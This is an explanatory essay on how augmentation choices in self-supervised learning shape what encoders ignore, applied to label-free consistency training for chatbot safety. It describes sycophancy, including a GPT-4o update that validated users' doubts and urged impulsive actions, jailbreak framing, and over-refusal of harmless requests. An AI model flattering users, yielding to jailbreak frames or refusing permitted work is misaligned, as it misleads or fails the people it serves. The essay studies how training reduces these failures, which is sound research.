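# What Data Augmentation in Self-Supervised Learning Implies for Label-Free Safety Training

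## Pairs of inputs, invariance and safety training without labels

Self-supervised learning methods train neural networks on unlabelled data. The developer sets a task whose solution is already in the data. With text, a program hides a word and the network predicts it from the words around it. Large language models grew out of tasks of this kind. With images, a common task is to match two altered copies of the same photograph. Whoever picks the alterations also decides what the network learns to ignore, because a feature that differs at random between the copies doesn't help match them.

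Since 2024, researchers have used the same technique to make chatbots safer, and call it consistency training. They take a request, add something that should make no difference (such as the user's guess at the answer), and train the model to respond to both versions alike. The model's response to the plain version serves as the target, so nobody has to write the right answer. But a model trained to ignore a kind of information may also ignore it when it matters.

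### Two crops of one photograph

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a method that makes two altered versions of each training image. From a photograph of a dog on a beach, for example, a program cuts two random rectangles, scales both to the same size, shifts their colours at random and blurs them a little. One crop may show the dog's head, and the other its hind legs and some sand. Each such change is called an augmentation, and the two crops form a positive pair, which means two inputs that training pushes the network to treat alike.

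Each crop then goes through an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called its representation. In SimCLR's standard set-up, the list has 2,048 entries. Training adjusts the encoder until the two crops give similar lists, although SimCLR actually compares the outputs of a small extra network on top of the encoder, which the researchers discard after training. The researchers use labels only at the end, when they freeze the encoder and fit a linear classifier to its representations to see how much information they contain. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories, that classifier named the right category 76.5% of the time, which matched a ResNet-50 network trained on labels throughout.

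An encoder is invariant to a feature of the input if changing that feature leaves the representation the same. An encoder can make every positive pair agree perfectly by giving every image the same list of numbers, a failure known as collapse. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR prevent this by also pushing apart the representations of different photographs, called negatives. A batch of 8,192 photographs yields 16,384 crops, so each positive pair has 16,382 negatives. Non-contrastive methods use no negatives. In *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, Chen and He (2020) trained a working encoder on positive pairs alone by using a stop-gradient, which treats one side of the pair as a fixed target during training and moves only the other. Lee and Lee (2025) note in *Implicit Contrastive Representation Learning with Guided Stop-gradient* that contrastive methods perform worse when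 negatives are few, while many positive-only methods depend on an asymmetry between the two sides of the network to avoid collapse.

The colour shift in the beach example is meant to stop the network from matching crops by colour alone. Chen and colleagues noticed that different crops of one photograph tend to share a palette, and that a histogram of pixel intensities alone is enough to tell photographs apart. They conjectured that a network trained only on crops would match colours without learning much about dogs. Distorting the colours also makes the encoder less likely to record colour. This is harmless for telling dogs from boats but unhelpful for telling ripe tomatoes from green ones.

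### How developers train language models to behave

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages in which developers build a chatbot. In pre-training, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples, from which it learns language and general knowledge. Post-training then shapes how it behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples, which OpenAI described in its own case as "ideal responses written by humans", in a passage quoted in Willison's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and training rewards the kind they prefer. Anthropic describes the same order for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it released in September 2026, with pre-training for language ability followed by "substantial post-training" toward the values in the document it calls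 Claude's constitution.

Models that have gone through all this can still be sycophantic, shifting their answers toward what the user appears to believe or want. For example, a model that answers 4 when asked for 2+2 might answer 5 if first told that a maths expert usually does. Researchers measure sycophancy by adding a hint that names a wrong option and counting how much more often the model picks that option than it does without the hint. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) reports a difference of 23 percentage points for GPT-3.5-Turbo when the user simply suggested an answer. Sycophancy can do more damage outside multiple-choice tests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released on April 25, 2025, that made the model validate users' doubts, fuel their anger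 and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

A jailbreak is a prompt framed to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. For example, a school's chatbot might refuse to give a pupil the answers to next week's quiz, but agree to write a short story in which a teacher reads them aloud. Over-refusal is the opposite fault, in which a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program on a laptop.

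Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, classify sycophancy and jailbreaks as failures of invariance, in which the model behaves well on a clean prompt but badly when content is added. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) expresses invariance as f(g(x)) = f(x) for every x, where x is the prompt, g is the rewrite that adds the hint or the frame, and f is the model's behavior. Over-refusal is a failure of too much invariance. The model that refuses to discuss frozen programs treats two requests alike even though they differ in the one respect that matters. More of this kind of consistency training can make over-refusal worse, which is why Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested their jailbreak-trained models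 on both attacks and harmless requests that resemble them.

### The general objective and its four choices

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write one formula that covers the whole family of methods. Training minimises

L = E d( f(x, t₁), f(x, t₂) )

Here x is a prompt, t₁ and t₂ are two ways of presenting it or of sampling from the model, f is the aspect of the model's behaviour or internal state that has to agree, and d is a distance between the two results. E is the average over prompts and pairs (t₁, t₂).

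Suppose f is the probability that the model picks option B. That probability is 0.1 on the plain prompt and 0.6 on the wrapped prompt, where the user says they like B. With the absolute difference as d, the loss for this pair is 0.5. Training can bring the loss to zero by lowering 0.6 to 0.1, raising 0.1 to 0.6, or moving both to a value in between. The formula doesn't favor any of these outcomes, because it doesn't take into account whether B is correct. For this reason, the methods that train on plain and wrapped prompts hold the model's output on the plain prompt fixed and change only its output on the wrapped one.

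Anyone who applies the formula makes four choices, whether or not they think of them as such.

The source of perturbations is the part closest to image augmentation. It may be a rewrite of the prompt, such as a paraphrase, an added user opinion or a fictional frame. It may also be a request for the same answer in another format, or a second sample from the same model on the same prompt.

Methods also differ in what must match across a pair of inputs. Chua and colleagues' bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) matches the words of the answer, while Irpan and colleagues' activation consistency training (ACT) matches the numbers inside the network as it reads the prompt. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) adds two more internal targets: the attention weights, which govern how strongly the model draws on each earlier word, and the hidden values of the layers between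 the attention steps. Other researchers match only how often the model gives a particular answer.

The distance has to suit the target. For text it is usually cross-entropy, which is large when the model assigns the target answer a low probability; for activations it is the squared difference. If the whole answer must match word for word, training penalises changes in tone as well as verdict, whereas a distance between two rates lets tone and wording vary.

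Finally, the developer chooses how training enforces agreement. They can collect answers to plain prompts and fine-tune the model to give the same answers to wrapped ones, add the distance directly to the training loss, or reward agreement through reinforcement learning. Some procedures instead filter the model's answers. In one that Africa and Mani tested, the model answers in three formats, and an answer becomes training data only if the standard-format answer agrees with at least one of the others.

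The table sets the parts of image self-supervision beside their counterparts in consistency training on plain and wrapped prompts.

| Part | Image self-supervision | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | Cropping, colour distortion, blur | Added opinion, fictional frame, paraphrase |
| Positive pair | Two crops of one photograph | Plain prompt and wrapped prompt |
| What must agree | Representations | Answers, internal activations or answer rates |
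| Target | Each crop serves as target for the other | The model's behaviour on the plain prompt |
| What keeps different inputs distinct | Negatives, or a stop-gradient with an asymmetric network | Separate targets for separate prompts, often with ordinary instruction data mixed in |
| Starting point | Untrained encoder | Model that already has language and safety training |

The correspondence is weakest in the row on targets. Neither crop of the dog is the correct one, so the two can take turns supplying the target. A plain prompt and its wrapped version can't trade places like this, because the method assumes that the model already behaves well on the plain one. Han and colleagues build this assumption into their procedure, in which a frozen copy of the model receives the plain prompt and scores the answers that the model in training gives to the wrapped one. They also reverse the arrangement,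 so that the input with more text supplies the target. To train a model to give safety warnings unprompted, they include a relevant safety fact in the frozen copy's input and withhold it from the model in training, which must learn to recall it.

The two kinds of training also start from different models. An image encoder begins with random weights, and the augmentations shape the features it learns. A chatbot that enters consistency training can already use a user's remarks, sometimes helpfully, so training it for invariance weakens an existing ability.

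### What "label-free" means

An older technique called consistency regularisation links the image methods to the chatbot methods. In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier in the usual way on a few labelled examples. They added a second loss on many unlabelled examples, which penalised the classifier for giving an example and its augmented copy different predictions. A fixed copy of the network supplied the target prediction. For text, they paraphrased each passage by translating it from English into French and back. With 20 labelled film reviews, the classifier reached an error rate of 4.20%, lower than that of the best earlier model, which was trained on 25,000.

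Xie and colleagues explained that the consistency loss carries label information from labelled examples to unlabelled ones, so the method needs some labels. Consistency training for chatbots drops the labelled part of the loss, but the model's earlier safety training plays a similar role. The model refuses a plainly worded harmful request because people trained it to, and consistency training extends that refusal to the same request wrapped in jailbreak text. Irpan and colleagues, who count the work of Xie and colleagues among their antecedents, say that their method spreads existing good behaviour and does not teach new kinds. They see this as an advantage because stored model answers go out of date when a developer changes its guidelines, while fresh targets generated from the current model follow the change.

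"Label-free" here means only that nobody writes or grades the target answers. Chua and colleagues did not even need to know which answer was correct, because they chose at random which option the user's hint would favour. Africa and Mani write "largely label-free", and Irpan and colleagues write "largely self-supervised". "Largely" is accurate because people still make several decisions that carry much the same information as labels.

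Researchers choose the prompts, and those can come with human judgments attached. For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues started from HarmBench, a published list of harmful instructions, so someone had already judged each request, though not the model's answer. Researchers also choose how to filter the pairs. The same team kept only those in which the model refused the plain prompt and complied with the wrapped one, which left between 830 and 1,330 pairs depending on the model. Without such a filter, training could make a model consistently unsafe. Labels are also used to pick the best training run. Irpan and colleagues set the learning rate for their sycophancy experiments using a score that includes accuracy on questions with known answers.

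The most important decision is which rewrites to use. Xie and colleagues call an augmentation valid only if the changed example keeps the correct label of the original. Anyone who applies a rule such as "add the user's opinion to the question" assumes this for thousands of pairs without checking each one. The assumption is sound when the user is guessing but less sound when the user has just looked up the answer, and both users may phrase their remark identically.

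Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested how consistency training affects a model's use of correct hints. They trained two small open models with four consistency methods. In every case the models followed misleading hints less, but hints naming the correct answer lost about as much influence as hints naming a wrong one. The score used to choose learning rates gave no credit for following a correct hint, so it could not reflect this loss. Anyone who wants to use the method therefore has to decide which rewrites the model should treat as making no difference, and find out what else it learns to ignore as a result.

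## What the choice of augmentation decides in theory

Since 2020, researchers have proved theorems about what a model learns to ignore. The theorems cover an encoder that starts from random weights and trains until its loss can fall no further, which is a simpler case than a chatbot. Roughly, such an encoder discards the information that the augmentations vary and keeps the rest. Later work has found that the network's architecture and training details also matter, which makes the theorems harder to apply to language models.

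### The InfoNCE loss

SimCLR and many other contrastive methods use a loss called InfoNCE. For one positive pair, x and y, it is

L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(s_M/τ) ) ]

and training minimises the average of L over many pairs. The encoder f scales every representation to length 1, which makes it a point on the surface of a sphere. The similarity s⁺ is the dot product f(x)·f(y), which is 1 when the two points coincide and −1 when they lie on opposite sides. The similarities s₁ to s_M compare y in the same way with M negatives. The temperature τ is a positive number that the developer sets, and a low temperature makes small differences in similarity count for more. The fraction in brackets can be read as the probability of picking y's true partner out of a line-up of M + 1 candidates.

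Suppose τ is 0.5, the positive pair has similarity 0.9, and each of three negatives has similarity 0.1. The fraction is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. A collapsed encoder makes all four similarities equal to 1, so the fraction falls to 0.25 and the loss rises to 1.39. Collapse is therefore a poor solution even though the positive pair agrees perfectly.

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, proved that this loss has two parts. As the number of negatives grows, the average of L, minus log M, approaches

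−(1/τ) E[ f(x)·f(y) ] + E log E[ exp( f(x)·f(x⁻)/τ ) ]

where x⁻ is an input drawn independently of x. In the second term, the inner average runs over x⁻ and the outer one over x. The first term measures alignment and reaches its minimum only when both members of every positive pair have the same representation. The second measures uniformity. It reaches its minimum when the representations spread evenly over the sphere, which also rules out dimensional collapse, where they fill only some of the available dimensions. The gap between the loss and this limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√M.

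An encoder trained on a finite collection can't achieve both properties perfectly. With 1,000 photographs, perfect alignment puts all the crops of each photograph at one point, and 1,000 points don't cover a sphere. The split into two properties still describes real training fairly well. When Wang and Isola dropped the contrastive loss and trained directly on simple measures of the two properties, the encoders did as well or better on later tasks.

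The developer's choice of which inputs to pair affects only the alignment term. Alignment removes whatever differs between x and y from the representation, and uniformity makes the encoder preserve as much as it can of everything else.

### Content and style

Under suitable assumptions, we can state exactly which information remains. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021), von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues suppose that two kinds of hidden variables generate each image: content variables c, which augmentation never changes, and style variables s, which it may change. In the photograph of the dog on the beach, the breed would be content and the palette would be style. A fixed rendering function maps (c, s) to the image x and (c, s̃), where s̃ is the altered style, to the augmented copy x̃.

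Their main theorem concerns an encoder g that outputs as many numbers as there are content variables and minimises

E ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

The first term is the average squared distance between the two representations. H is entropy, which measures how spread out the representations are. At the minimum, the encoder's output contains all the information about content and depends on nothing else.

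The proof starts from an encoder whose output depends only on content. Its output is the same for x and x̃, and it can spread its outputs evenly, so it attains the lowest possible value of both terms. Any other encoder at the minimum must therefore also give the same output for both members of every pair. Its output cannot depend on a style variable anywhere, because augmentation would sometimes change that variable there and the two outputs would differ. It also cannot drop part of the content, because its outputs would then spread less widely. InfoNCE with many negatives approximates the same sum of agreement and spread, and von Kügelgen and colleagues take this as an explanation of why SimCLR works.

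The theorem requires that each image determine its hidden variables, that those variables be continuous, and that every style variable have some chance of changing over at least a small range. It also assumes unlimited data and training that finds the global minimum. It doesn't require the variables to be independent. In simulations with five content and five style variables, a regression on the learned representation explained 98% to 100% of the variance in content. It explained only 7% of the variance in style when style was independent of content and always changed, but 80% when content influenced style, because content then predicts much of the style.

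The results were messier for rendered pictures of seven kinds of object. When the researchers changed the hidden hue variables directly, a classifier could identify the kind of object perfectly from the representation. When they distorted the colours of the finished picture instead, it scored only 0.42. Rotating the picture also moved the object, so one augmentation changed two hidden variables. People design augmentations to change pixels or words, and it is hard to be sure which hidden variables an augmentation alters. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that the choice of augmentation implicitly defines what counts as content, and they urge particular care in safety-critical fields such as medical imaging.

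The theorem also recovers content only as a block, so the separate variables may be mixed together. *Variance Fingerprints* (Smith, 2026) lets the content variables fluctuate around a fixed average by recorded amounts. The method can then separate variables that respond differently to those amounts, and it did so almost perfectly in synthetic tests. For a chatbot, separating intent from expertise would make it easier to see which one a rewrite affects, but Smith tested only synthetic data and simple shapes.

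### How much a pair should share

The content theorem takes the augmentation as given. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, asked which augmentation to choose. They used mutual information, written I(a; b), which is the number of bits that knowing a reveals about b. Let v₁ and v₂ be the two copies of an input x, and let y be the answer that some later task requires. They recommend minimising

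I(v₁; v₂) subject to I(v₁; y) = I(v₂; y) = I(x; y)

Tian and colleagues propose the InfoMin principle, which says that the two augmented copies of an input should each contain everything that bears on the answer and share as little else as possible. If the copies share less information than the task needs, the encoder loses something useful. If they share more, it also records irrelevant detail, which can make it generalise worse. In one experiment, they trained encoders on pairs of patches from the same photograph and varied the distance between the patches from 64 to 384 pixels. As the distance grew, accuracy on later tasks rose and then fell, peaking at 128 pixels.

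The principle is proved only for an encoder that keeps exactly what the two copies share. It also requires knowing the task in advance, because the formula contains y. A developer without labels has to supply the same information some other way, usually by judging what the task needs.

### Three bits of a prompt

For example, suppose a prompt has three independent features: the user's intent (harmless or harmful), the opinion they state (A or B) and their expertise (novice or professional). If both values of each feature are equally likely, fully describing one of the eight possible prompts takes 3 bits.

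A developer now uses a rewriter that resamples the opinion, and requires the representation r to agree exactly on every pair, so r(intent, A, expertise) = r(intent, B, expertise) for every intent and level of expertise. The eight prompts fall into four pairs, so r can take at most four values and carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Suppose the rewriter also changes expertise by accident, perhaps because adding a confident opinion makes novices sound like professionals. The prompts then fall into two groups of four, so r can take at most two values. It carries at most 1 bit and can't encode expertise, although nobody decided that the model should ignore it.

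The table is based on the assumption that a good answer depends on the user's intent and expertise. For example, a nurse and a patient who ask about the same medicine need different levels of detail.

| What the rewriter resamples | Groups that must agree | Most that r can carry | By the InfoMin principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Eight single prompts | 3 bits | Too much shared |
| Opinion | Four pairs | 2 bits | Right amount |
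| Opinion and expertise | Two groups of four | 1 bit | Too little shared |

These figures are upper bounds. A collapsed representation also agrees on every pair, but it carries no information. The uniformity term, or something with the same effect, brings r up to the bound.

The ceiling does not depend on how often the accident happens. If one rewrite in a thousand changes expertise, exact agreement on all pairs still leaves at most 1 bit. The information that a typical pair shares falls only gradually as accidents become more common. If the rewriter resamples expertise in 10% of cases, the plain and rewritten prompts differ in expertise 5% of the time and still share about 1.71 bits. The harm from occasional accidents therefore depends on how strictly training enforces agreement.

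The example also assumes that the user's opinion carries no information about the correct answer. If users are right 80% of the time on a question with two possible answers, their opinion carries about 0.28 bits of information about the correct answer, which a model loses by ignoring it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that style may be worth keeping because it may correlate with the task. They add that relying on content alone is provably the best policy when someone can alter the style adversarially. A jailbreak frame fits that description better than an honest user's guess does, which is a reason to train for invariance to jailbreak frames more readily than for invariance to users' guesses.

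### Chains of rewrites

Exact agreement is transitive, so if r(a) = r(b) and r(b) = r(c), then r(a) = r(c). Suppose a paraphraser rewrites questions about a dog that has eaten chocolate, and may replace any amount below with the next one.

1. a crumb of chocolate
2. a bit of chocolate
3. some chocolate
4. quite a lot of chocolate
5. a whole bar of dark chocolate

A reviewer could approve each replacement as a loose paraphrase. But if the model represents both questions in each of the four pairs identically, it must also represent the first and last questions identically, even though the owner can ignore the crumb and should call a vet about the bar. The developer never paired those two questions, so checking pairs one at a time would not reveal the problem.

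Approximate agreement allows the answer to change slightly at each step. If the probability of recommending a vet may change by at most 0.05 per step, it can change by at most 0.2 over four steps, which still isn't enough for sensible advice at both ends. A loss that averages over pairs is less strict, because the model can change its answer sharply at one step and incur a penalty there, especially if that step is rare in the training data.

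The same transitivity explains why contrastive learning works at all. Two French bulldogs may look quite different, and no crop or colour shift turns one photograph into the other. But a series of other bulldogs connects them, each close enough to the next to share an augmented copy. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, describe these connections as a graph. Its points are all the augmented images that could occur, whether or not they appear in the training set. The link between two of them has a weight equal to the probability that a random natural image produces both:

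w(x, x′) = E[ A(x | x̄) · A(x′ | x̄) ]

Here x̄ is the natural image and A(x | x̄) is the probability that augmentation turns it into x. Two crops of one dog are linked, while a crop of a cat and a crop of a dog almost never are.

They then define a loss that resembles InfoNCE:

L = −2 E[ f(x)·f(x⁺) ] + E[ (f(x)·f(x⁻))² ]

where x⁺ is the partner of x and x⁻ is an unrelated input. They proved that minimising it amounts to spectral clustering, an older technique that finds the groups in a graph from the leading eigenvectors of its matrix of weights. The encoder learns the groups without anyone naming them.

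Their guarantee depends on two quantities. The first, α, limits how often augmentation makes the class unrecoverable: the best possible classifier, given only the augmented copy, errs with probability at most α. The second, ρ, measures how well each cluster holds together. If the graph has m natural clusters, then however one cuts it into m + 1 parts, at least one part has a fraction ρ or more of its link weight leading outside. If the representation has more than twice as many numbers as there are clusters, and the network is expressive enough to reach the minimum, a linear classifier on the representation has an error of order at most

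α / ρ²

up to constant and logarithmic factors. With α at 0.0001 and ρ at 0.1, the ratio is 0.01. If ten times as many augmentations cross between classes, it rises to 0.1.

The bound allows for rare accidental changes, whereas requiring exact agreement does not. In the three-bit example, suppose training pairs two independent rewrites of each prompt, and each rewrite has a 10% chance of resampling expertise. The normalised matrix of weights then has four positive eigenvalues: 1, 1, 0.81 and 0.81. The two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1 record intent, and the two with eigenvalue 0.81 add expertise. A four-dimensional representation therefore keeps expertise, but a two-dimensional one drops it. If every rewrite resampled expertise, the two smaller eigenvalues would be zero and a representation of any size would lose expertise.

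α is the main concern when choosing rewrites. It rises when rewrites drop a detail that the answer depends on. For example, "My dog ate some chocolate" could be a rewrite of the message about the crumb or the one about the bar, so nobody can tell from it which advice is right. Varied rewrites that keep those details raise ρ, because they connect more phrasings of the same request.

### Working backwards from the representation

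The results so far describe what an encoder learns from a given augmentation. In *A Theoretical Characterization of Optimal Data Augmentations in Self-Supervised Learning*, Feigin, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2024) instead started with a target representation and asked which augmentation would produce it. They proved that such an augmentation always exists for three common losses, under mild conditions on the data and the target representation. It can be a single transformation applied half the time, with the input otherwise left unchanged.

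For two of the losses, the transformation removes every feature that the desired representation doesn't use. Training the model to represent the original and transformed inputs alike then teaches it to ignore those features. The transformed inputs needn't look like real data, and those that Feigin and colleagues computed for handwritten digits looked unlike the originals. A rewritten prompt might likewise be useful even if no user would write it, although nobody has proved this for language models.

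This result has two large limits. The construction starts from the desired representation, so it can't help a developer who doesn't already have one. And the proof covers kernel models, which use a fixed set of features and learn only how to weight them. When the researchers changed the kernel, they needed visibly different augmentations to reach the same representation. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025) restates the theorem but still describes theoretical understanding of augmentation choice as limited.

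### Why architecture and training also decide

The dependence on the kernel illustrates a broader objection. In *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) argued that augmentations and the value of the loss can't by themselves explain what an encoder learns. In their simplest example, each input has many coordinates, each +1 or −1, and the correct label depends on the first few. The augmentation leaves those unchanged and shrinks the rest by a random factor, so it appears to mark exactly the right information as content.

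Two representations reach the same minimal loss of 4.939 on this problem. A linear classifier labels every input correctly on one and does no better than guessing on the other. Trained networks fell in between, and a lower loss didn't mean better accuracy.

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed, good | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed, bad | 4.939 | 50% |
| Small neural network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
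| Same network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear model | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The bad solution exists because shrinking a coordinate doesn't change its sign. A flexible encoder can use the signs to identify the original input, and no two inputs share an augmented copy. In the graph of HaoChen and colleagues, each input's copies are therefore disconnected from every other input's. The loss rewards the encoder for separating inputs but not for placing inputs of the same class near one another. Saunshi and colleagues proved that in this situation any representation, however good, has a counterpart with equal or lower loss and accuracy close to chance. The linear model avoids the problem because it can't express the bad solution.

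Real augmentations may be close to this case. The researchers trained a classifier to identify which of 5,000 photographs of the same class an augmented image came from, and it was right more than 99.5% of the time. They also tested news articles on four topics, using an augmentation that deleted 30% of the words at random. A model that averaged word vectors sorted the articles by topic with about 90% accuracy. A Transformer, the architecture behind today's chatbots, reached a very low contrastive loss but failed to sort the articles. It failed again with an augmentation that showed it either half of the article, but did well once the researchers added the full text as a third option. Existing theory did not predict that improvement.

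HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, responded by including the architecture in their theory. They showed that a model of limited capacity recovers the clusters that suit its architecture and leaves out many others in the data. This limit can help if those clusters are also the ones the task needs.

Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, found a related problem in the geometry of the representation. They proved that InfoNCE recovers all the hidden variables with their distances intact only if augmentation can vary every one of them. If augmentation holds some fixed, the encoder can lower its loss by shrinking the others, since this brings the two copies closer while barely reducing uniformity. In synthetic tests, a flexible network recovered the hidden variables almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.99)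 when augmentation varied all of them. When augmentation held one fixed, R² fell to between 0.05 and 0.25 in four of the five cases and to 0.72 in the fifth. Encoders designed to invert the process that generated the data raised R² to at least 0.88.

This is compatible with the theorem on content and style, which guarantees only that the content is present in some invertible form. That form may be too distorted for a simple classifier to use.

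### What carries over to a chatbot with a frozen target

Consistency training on plain and wrapped prompts violates most of the assumptions behind these theorems. The model doesn't start from random weights, and fine-tuning is usually too brief to reach a global minimum. The ceilings in the three-bit example are where training would end if it continued until agreement was exact. A short run may weaken an opinion's influence without erasing it.

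There is also no uniformity term. The frozen copy serves the same purpose because it gives different plain prompts different targets, and a model that gave every prompt the same answer would fit those targets badly. But this protects only the distinctions that appear in the targets. If the frozen model already gives the nurse and the patient the same answer, nothing in the loss preserves the difference between them.

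The requirement that an input determine its hidden variables also fails. No encoder can recover a difference that isn't in the text, such as whether the user guessed the answer or looked it up. This is consistent with what Gupta and colleagues found about correct hints.

Rewrites also vary much less than the theorems assume. A few templates for adding an opinion don't cover the full range of ways to add one, so the theorems guarantee nothing about other phrasings. A wrapper that adds a sentence also usually leaves the plain prompt intact, so anyone could tell which prompt it came from. Saunshi and colleagues showed that the loss alone determines very little in this situation, so how far the training generalises must depend heavily on what the model learned earlier. That earlier learning could help. The Transformer that failed on news articles had no pre-training, so its failure is weak evidence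 about chatbots.

When the target is frozen, transitivity takes effect over repeated rounds of training. In the chocolate example, suppose each question is the plain prompt for the next one in the list. One round trains the model to answer each question as the frozen copy answered the one before it. The question about the whole bar gets the old answer to "quite a lot", which is probably still sensible. But if the developer then freezes the new model and repeats the procedure, the answers move along another step. After four rounds of perfect training, the question about the whole bar gets the original answer to the question about the crumb. Irpan and colleagues recommend refreshing the targets to keep them up to date, but this also lets errors in the rewrites accumulate over rounds.

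One form of the problem appears in the first round. If "some chocolate" is a rewrite of both the crumb and the bar, it has two conflicting targets. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as it occurs among the targets, and squared distance between activations is lowest when the model produces the average of the target activations. When the two origins are equally common, half of the owners who write "some chocolate" get advice meant for a crumb. When 95% of cases come from one origin, the model's output mostly matches that origin's target, so occasional bad rewrites do limited damage here too.

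The limit on information also still holds, but only for whatever training requires to agree. If training matches answers, the model's internal activations may still record the user's opinion. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with image classifiers, where adding features that the final layer ignored left every prediction unchanged but made the representation markedly more sensitive to colour changes and cropping. If training matches activations, the limit extends to the activations it compares, so an accidental change of expertise can remove information from them, a loss that the answers alone would not reveal.

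Finally, the loss can be low even when the rewrites are wrong. In the three-bit example, the outputs of a model that ignores expertise can agree perfectly on every pair, whether or not expertise should have affected the answer. Detecting the mistake requires a sensitivity pair, which is two similar prompts that should get different answers, such as the nurse's question and the patient's.

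## What image and text encoders lost to their augmentations

Between 2020 and 2023, researchers tested the theory's main prediction by measuring what information trained encoders had lost. The encoders had lost much of the information that their augmentations varied, and sometimes information that nobody had meant to vary. Average accuracy often rose anyway, so the usual benchmark score didn't reveal the loss.

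### Which changes an encoder learns to ignore

In *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020) compared a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels with two encoders trained without them. One used MoCo v2, a contrastive method like SimCLR that draws its negatives from a stored queue. The other used PIRL, which crops more aggressively by also cutting each crop into nine pieces. For each unit in an encoder's output, they chose a threshold so that the unit fired on roughly as many images as one category contains. They then checked whether the unit kept firing when one property of the object changed. The table gives the average for the ten best units, as a percentage of the highest possible score.

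| What changes | Trained with labels | MoCo v2 | PIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the object is visible | 80.9 | 84.2 | 84.5 |
| Viewpoint | 89.5 | 85.2 | 85.8 |
| Direction of the light | 94.6 | 90.3 | 87.7 |
| Colour of the light | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| The object itself, within one category | 66.1 | 62.5 | 53.0 |

The contrastive encoders beat the supervised one only on partly hidden objects, a condition that cropping imitates. Cropping a photo of a dog can't show the dog from another angle, so it does little to teach tolerance of new viewpoints. The contrastive loss also treats every other dog as a negative and pushes its embedding away, which explains the low scores in the last row.

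Cropping can also pair unrelated objects. One crop of a living room may show a couch and another a refrigerator, and training then pushes the encoder to represent them alike. Purushwalkam and Gupta argue that the method succeeds anyway because most ImageNet photographs centre on one object, so two crops usually show parts of the same thing. Cropping could therefore do more damage when the training images are cluttered scenes.

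In *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, Ericsson and Gouk (2021) trained three encoders that differed only in their augmentations. All were ResNet-50 networks trained with MoCo v2 on ImageNet. The first saw only crops and horizontal flips, the second only colour shifts, greyscale and blur, and the third all five. They measured how similar each encoder's representation of a picture remained after the picture was changed, with 1 meaning identical. They also fitted simple models on the frozen representations to solve other tasks.

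| Test | Crops and flips | Colour, greyscale and blur | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity after rotation | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Similarity after a hue shift | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Similarity across real viewpoints of one object | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Similarity across real camera exposures | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy at naming flowers | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Locating facial landmarks (R²) | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.47 |

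None of the three encoders saw rotated pictures in training, yet the one trained on crops and flips became fairly insensitive to rotation. The invariance also extended to related changes, including real ones such as a new camera angle. Sometimes the effect was unexpected. When a spotlight moved around an object, the output of the encoder trained on crops and flips changed less than that of the encoder trained on colour shifts (0.90 against 0.79, where higher means more invariant). The researchers note that a moving spotlight in a dim room hides parts of the object, much as a crop does.

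The standard set of five augmentations suits flowers but not faces. The encoder trained without crops was best at finding the corner of an eye, which requires knowing where things are. Its score on flowers was no better than an untrained network's (0.21). Colour loss can't be the only reason, because this encoder also scored just 0.57 on a standard test of recognising ordinary objects, where the third encoder scored 0.87. The lack of cropping probably hurt it in general.

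Most of these losses were partial. On rendered scenes, Ericsson and Gouk could explain 93% of the variance in an object's colour using representations from the encoder trained on crops and flips, and 56% using those from the encoder trained on colour shifts. For the spotlight's colour, the figures were 91% and 22%. Cropping removed much less information, and 89% of the variance in the object's horizontal position could still be explained. An augmentation's name is therefore a poor guide to how much information it removes.

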